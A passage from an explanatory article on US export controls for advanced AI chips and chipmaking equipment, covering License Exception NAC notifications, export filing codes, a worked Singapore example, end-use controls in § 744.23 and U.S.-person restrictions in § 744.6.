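A questioner suggested that BIS publish a list of eligible chips to reduce the burden on exporters, and BIS refused for a similar reason. That reason explains why a list could not promise approval, but BIS could have listed the chips that meet the technical parameters and warned that it would still review the buyer. It already expects to know the density of most chips, and a list would have saved each exporter from having to establish it. Several exporters may have to file for the same product, because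 each confirmation is valid only for the exporter who submitted the notification.

### The export filing and encryption

After receiving the confirmation number, the exporter files shipment data in the Automated Export System, using license code C67 for NAC and entering the confirmation number in the license number field. Shipments that need no notification have a separate code, C68. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, a notice on the split between NAC and ACA, covers that code.

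In the export filing for a chip in 3A001.z, the exporter enters 3A001 as the ECCN and puts ".z" at the start of the commodity description. The filing is mandatory for .z items going to any country, even if the shipment is worth less than $2,500.

BIS explained in the FAQs that a .z item keeps the license requirements of its original ECCN and adds those for advanced computing, but the regulation at the time reduced the requirements for many destinations. A computer in 4A003 normally needed a license for almost every country on national security grounds. Under the October 2023 text, putting a 3A090 chip in it moved it into 4A003.z, which needed a license for far fewer countries, so a more powerful computer could face looser controls. BIS corrected the mistake in April 2024.

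Many chips and servers have security functions that place them in the EAR's encryption category, which has its own license exception, ENC. The FAQs told exporters of 5A002.z and 5A992.z items to meet the requirements of both NAC and ENC, which can mean submitting a classification request as well as a notification. The current condition in § 740.8 lists 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5D002.z but not 5A992.z, so the FAQ answer is broader than the regulation on 5A992.z.

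### Which answers became binding

In April 2024, BIS wrote several of its FAQ answers into § 740.8, including the encryption condition and the duty to notify BIS about exports to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS also added the required technical data and the STELA procedure, correcting its earlier statement that it would contact exporters who could use NAC.

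The FAQs had left open whether an exporter had to notify BIS before every shipment. The rule allows one notification to cover several shipments if the end user and items stay the same and the totals do not exceed the quantity and dollar value on the notification. Those amounts can be estimates of future sales, but the exporter still needs a purchase order for every shipment.

The six-item maximum, the exclusion of distributors and the restriction of each confirmation to one exporter remained guidance, found in the FAQs but not in § 740.8. Exporters still have little reason to ignore them, because BIS can return a notification that does not comply.

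### A worked case: 500 chips for Singapore

Suppose a US exporter receives an order for 500 gaming cards from the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The cards have a TPP of 5285, like the RTX 4090, and the exporter will ship them in batches of 200, 200 and 100. The headquarters test applies because the ultimate parent is in China, and Singapore has also been a controlled destination since November 2026. The following steps use the 2024 wording of § 740.8.

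The cards are eligible for NAC because they are not designed or marketed for datacenters. The exporter then checks for other license requirements in Part 744, because NAC can't overcome most of them. It can overcome the headquarters requirement in § 744.23(a)(3) for a destination like Singapore, but not a requirement based on the Entity List or a military end use. It also can't overcome the new data center control. The 500 cards have a combined TPP of about 2.6 million, well below that control's threshold of 12 million, but they could push a data center with other controlled chips over the threshold.

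The exporter submits one notification for 500 cards at $2,000 each, worth $1 million in total, and names the subsidiary as the end user. If SNAP-R registers it on March 1, the answer is due by March 26. Once STELA confirms that NAC is available, the notification covers all three shipments. The exporter needs a purchase order for each shipment but doesn't have to wait another 25 days between them.

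Several changes would require a new notification:

- **More cards:** the customer orders another 50 after the exporter has used the full quantity.
- **A higher price:** the last 100 cards cost $2,500 each, which brings the total to $1.05 million even though the quantity is the same.
- **A different product:** the customer switches to another model that was not on the notification.
- **A different end user:** the cards go to the parent in China or to a sister company.
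- **A different exporter:** another supplier takes over the last shipment.

If the subsidiary later sends the cards to its parent in China, that is a reexport, and the subsidiary has to file its own notification. The exporter could have reduced the risk of a second filing by estimating a higher quantity and value at the start. But BIS considers quantity in its review, so an inflated estimate could make approval less likely.

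### Chips that need a license

For chips that don't qualify for License Exception NAC, BIS generally applies a presumption of denial to license applications for D:5 countries, Macau and entities headquartered there. Since January 15, 2026, however, it has reviewed certain exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

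BIS requires applicants to ensure that production for China does not take foundry capacity away from customers in the United States. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

This policy treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it receives the chip. The presumption of denial still applies to entities headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau but located in other countries, and to reexports to D:5 countries and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). A US exporter can therefore get case-by-case review for an H200 going to Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial if the same chip is going to the buyer's Singapore subsidiary.

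The presumption of denial for foreign subsidiaries may also affect the 500 gaming cards if BIS rejects the notification and the exporter applies for a license. In April 2024, BIS adopted case-by-case review under § 744.23 for NAC-eligible chips because it considered them less sensitive. But under the January 2026 rule, its policy takes priority when more than one review policy applies, and its presumption of denial appears broad enough to include these cards.

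## Chipmaking equipment and the work of U.S. persons

Whether a sale to a chip factory or a chipmaking equipment manufacturer requires a license can depend on what the buyer will make with the item. These end-use controls are in two paragraphs of section 744.23 of the EAR.

Paragraph (a)(2) covers chipmaking. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted EAR99 item, if it knows that a factory producing advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country will use the item to develop or produce chips. If the exporter doesn't know whether the factory produces such chips, the requirement applies only to equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 (electronics).

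Paragraph (a)(4) covers items on the Commerce Control List, but not EAR99 items, when they are for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in Macau or a D:5 country. It applies even if the equipment will make only older chips.

Commenters objected to that breadth, since foreign suppliers could generally ship equipment for older chips to China without a license. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that a Chinese equipment industry would weaken the controls on advanced factories, partly because some machines can make both older and newer chips. As a result, a company may be free to ship a finished machine to a Chinese factory that makes older chips, yet need a license to send listed parts to a Chinese firm building the same machine. BIS considered this consistent with its aim of stopping China from making its own tools.

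### Four definitions

The October 2023 definition of **advanced-node chips** covers three kinds: logic chips that have non-planar transistors or are made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. BIS revised the DRAM test in December 2024.

**Development** covers every stage before serial production, including building and testing prototypes and running pilot production.

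"Production" covers stages such as manufacture, integration, assembly and testing, but for paragraph (a)(2), BIS excludes "back-end" assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level.

**A facility** is a single building or outdoor area, not a company or a campus. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), the January set on the original controls, gave the example of a campus with 14-nanometer work in one building and 28-nanometer work in another. The two buildings are separate facilities, and only the 14-nanometer one is restricted. If both kinds of work are in one building, the whole building is restricted.

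In the December FAQs, BIS confirmed that a facility can extend beyond the clean room. It can include places that do late-stage product engineering or early manufacturing steps, and research factories that do not manufacture in volume.

### Screws and tubing

BIS says paragraph (a)(4) no longer covers ordinary EAR99 parts that go into chipmaking machines, such as screws and tubing, because the October 2023 rule limited the paragraph to listed items. The paragraph also doesn't cover parts used for repairs, even listed ones, because a finished machine has already been through development and production. But both EAR99 and listed parts can still need a license under (a)(2), depending on the factory.

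The table compares a screw with a listed equipment part from Category 3. It shows only whether § 744.23 requires a license. Other controls may apply to the listed part.

| Use in China | EAR99 screw | Listed part |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new machine | No | Yes |
| Repairing a machine in a factory known to make only older chips | No | No |
| Repairing a machine in a factory of unknown status | No | Yes |
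| Repairing a machine in an advanced-node factory | Yes | Yes |

The first answer is no longer "No" if the exporter knows that the new machine will go to an advanced-node factory, because the screw is then ultimately for making chips there and (a)(2) applies.

The FAQ answer is misleading on two of these results. When the factory's status is unknown, (a)(2) covers only Category 3 items. But BIS wrote that (a)(2) controls "all items subject to the EAR" and then quoted both of its parts, which suggests that a screw needs a license in that case too. The answer also ends by saying that a part used for repair does not meet the "production" or "development" criteria. Read alone, this could seem to exempt all repairs, but BIS explained in the equipment rule that repairs are outside (a)(4) and that exporters must check them against (a)(2).

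Another FAQ answer supports the stricter reading. BIS said that even EAR99 technology for maintaining or repairing equipment needs a license if it is for developing or producing chips at an advanced-node factory, so an unlisted repair manual can need one.

The rule for unknown factories is hardest on suppliers who sell through distributors. If a supplier knows that some of its Category 3 products go to Chinese chip factories but can't tell which factories make advanced chips, BIS requires a license for every shipment except those the supplier can show are outside the control. A customer's written assurance helps but is not enough on its own.

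### Upgrading a machine in an older factory

Suppose a Chinese-owned factory that makes only older chips asks a US toolmaker to upgrade one of the toolmaker's machines there. BIS said in the FAQs that the upgrade counts as "development" of chipmaking equipment, so the toolmaker needs a license under (a)(4) to supply the parts, software or technology.

This is hard to reconcile with the equipment rule. In that rule, BIS considered adding license exceptions for updates and repairs but decided they were unnecessary because (a)(4) covers only development and production. A software update apparently needs no license under (a)(4), while an upgrade does, but BIS did not explain how to distinguish an update from an upgrade.

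The toolmaker in the FAQ did not have to apply for a license, however, because BIS had issued a temporary general license, which authorizes a class of transactions for a limited time without individual applications. According to BIS, it had these main conditions:

- The exported items were on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest level of control.
- The recipient was developing or producing the equipment or parts at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country.
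- No entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country was the majority owner of that company.

The license did not authorize "indigenous" production, meaning work directed by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Although the Chinese factory had requested the upgrade, BIS reasoned that the toolmaker was still directing the work. It compared the case to a toolmaker developing an improved machine in China and selling it to a Chinese customer. The toolmaker could also direct a manufacturer from a country outside the US and allied groups to ship the equipment.

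A related question concerned a Chinese supplier that makes parts or equipment in ECCN 3B001 at the direction of a US or allied company located in China. BIS answered "Yes" when asked whether the supplier could transfer them under the temporary license. That answer seems broader than the license, since 3B001 items are also controlled for national security reasons. The license clearly covered less restricted inputs for making 3B001 parts, but its text did not cover transfers of the finished parts.

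The temporary license expired on December 31, 2025. BIS had said it gave toolmakers more time to find suppliers outside the embargoed countries or obtain individual licenses. In December 2024 BIS expanded it to cover newly added equipment classifications, according to *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), a notice about export filing codes, but did not make it permanent. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, an unofficial copy of the regulations from May 2026, marks the paragraph that contained the license "[Reserved]" and shows no replacement for toolmakers. The November 2026 rule did not amend that part of the EAR.

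A toolmaker planning the same upgrade today therefore needs an individual license unless a license exception applies. Under the current review policy, in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, BIS presumes denial for end users headquartered in China. If an equivalent foreign-made item is available without a license under § 744.23, BIS reviews the application case by case. In October 2023, it presumed approval if a foreign equivalent was outside the EAR. BIS also presumes approval for end users headquartered in the US or allied countries, including their factories in China if they pass the majority-ownership test.

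### Which activities of U.S. persons count

Section 744.23 applies only to items subject to the EAR. A Japanese machine with no US technology and little US content may not be subject to the EAR, but an American who helps supply it to a Chinese factory can still need a license under § 744.6. For this control, U.S. persons are US citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees and people with asylum, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States.

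BIS described three restricted activities in January 2023: authorizing a shipment or transfer, delivering the item, and servicing it. Servicing includes maintenance and repair, and the October 2023 rule added installation. The restrictions cover an executive who approves a shipment but generally not a clerk who only processes the order or sends the invoice. BIS also warned that a company may violate the EAR if it keeps information from its executives to avoid the license requirement.

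The restrictions in § 744.6(c)(2) cover three situations, all involving items that are *not* subject to the EAR. Paragraph (i) covers any item for making chips at an advanced-node factory, and paragraph (ii) covers Category 3 items for a factory of unknown status. Paragraph (iii) covers specified advanced chipmaking equipment, with its software and technology, going to Macau or any D:5 country, "regardless of end use or end user".

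### Why the exclusion protects employees but not US companies

An exclusion in § 744.6(d)(4) covers individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, unless an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the company. A U.S. engineer at a Japanese toolmaker can therefore service machines in China without a license under this section. The Japanese company doesn't need one either, because it is not a U.S. person.

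A US toolmaker still needs a license even though its engineer is excluded, because the company is itself a U.S. person. One questioner asked how a company could engage in these activities except through its personnel, and whether BIS meant to remove only the individual's liability. BIS said it did, because it wanted to end discrimination against U.S. persons who work for allied companies. Those companies would otherwise have had a reason not to employ Americans on Chinese projects.

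The exclusion depends on whom the individual is working for at the time. In BIS's example, a freelancer's work for a US or allied company is excluded, but the same person's work for a company headquartered elsewhere is not.

### Does the type of factory matter?

Two FAQ answers on advanced equipment seem to contradict each other. In V.Q3, someone asked whether the restrictions on authorizing and delivering this equipment apply only at advanced-node factories, as the restriction on servicing does. BIS began its answer with "Yes". But in V.A4, BIS said the type of factory is not relevant to paragraph (c)(2)(iii).

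The text of § 744.6 resolves most of this. Paragraph (c)(2)(iii) applies whatever the end use, but (d)(5) excludes servicing, including installation, unless it takes place at an advanced-node factory. That exclusion does not mention authorizing or delivering. The "Yes" in V.A3 makes sense only as an answer to the opening words of the question, which assumed that (c)(2)(iii) covers all three activities. V.A4 describes (c)(2)(iii) correctly but omits the servicing exclusion.

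For a US toolmaker dealing with advanced equipment outside the EAR at a Chinese-owned factory in China, the rules work out as follows:

| Factory | Authorizing or delivering | Servicing or installing |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced-node | License | License |
| Status unknown | License | License |
| Known to make only older chips | License | No license |

Paragraph (c)(2)(ii) requires a license for servicing at a factory whose status is unknown, and the servicing exclusion does not change that. A toolmaker relying on the exclusion therefore has to establish that the factory makes only older chips.

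### The prototype factory

One commenter described a research facility that makes only prototypes, does not intend to sell them, and is not capable of serial production. BIS did not say whether "production" occurs there and referred the case to the advisory opinion process. If "production" does occur there, and the prototypes are advanced-node chips, (a)(2) covers even EAR99 supplies.

An exporter can't safely treat "research only" as an exemption without establishing what the factory does. Under the definitions, prototypes and pilot production seem to count as development, since both come before serial production. BIS also wrote in the equipment rule that a facility where only development occurs is outside the control. But the purpose BIS gave was to avoid covering places that design consumer products such as smartphone chips. A factory that processes advanced wafers is different, and BIS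 wrote in the same passage that the control better captures research factories that do not manufacture in volume.

### What later rules changed

BIS amended § 744.23 in April 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. The FAQ answer on screws and tubing still holds for EAR99 parts, but paragraph (a)(4), on equipment, now covers more than it did when BIS wrote the FAQs. It is no longer limited to front-end machines, which process wafers, and it includes related software and technology. It also covers listed items for equipment that a Chinese-headquartered company develops or produces outside China, so a US supplier can need a license to send listed parts to a Chinese toolmaker's plant in Malaysia.

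Paragraph (a)(2) now also covers certain chip design software and technology if the exporter knows they will be used to design an advanced-node chip for production in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies even before any factory has begun making the chip.

Exporters had asked BIS to publish a list of restricted factories so that each exporter would not have to investigate them itself. In December 2024, BIS partly met this request by adding a "Footnote 5" designation to certain companies on the Entity List. Shipments to these companies have their own license requirements, and the current text exempts them from the two factory controls in (a)(2). The list is incomplete, so exporters still have to investigate other factories.

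The November 2026 rule does not appear to change the FAQ answers on equipment or U.S. persons. BIS mentioned neither subject in its summary, and Morrison Foerster does not list either among the main changes. But the rule amends Part 744, which contains § 744.6 and § 744.23, so exporters need to check the current wording of both.
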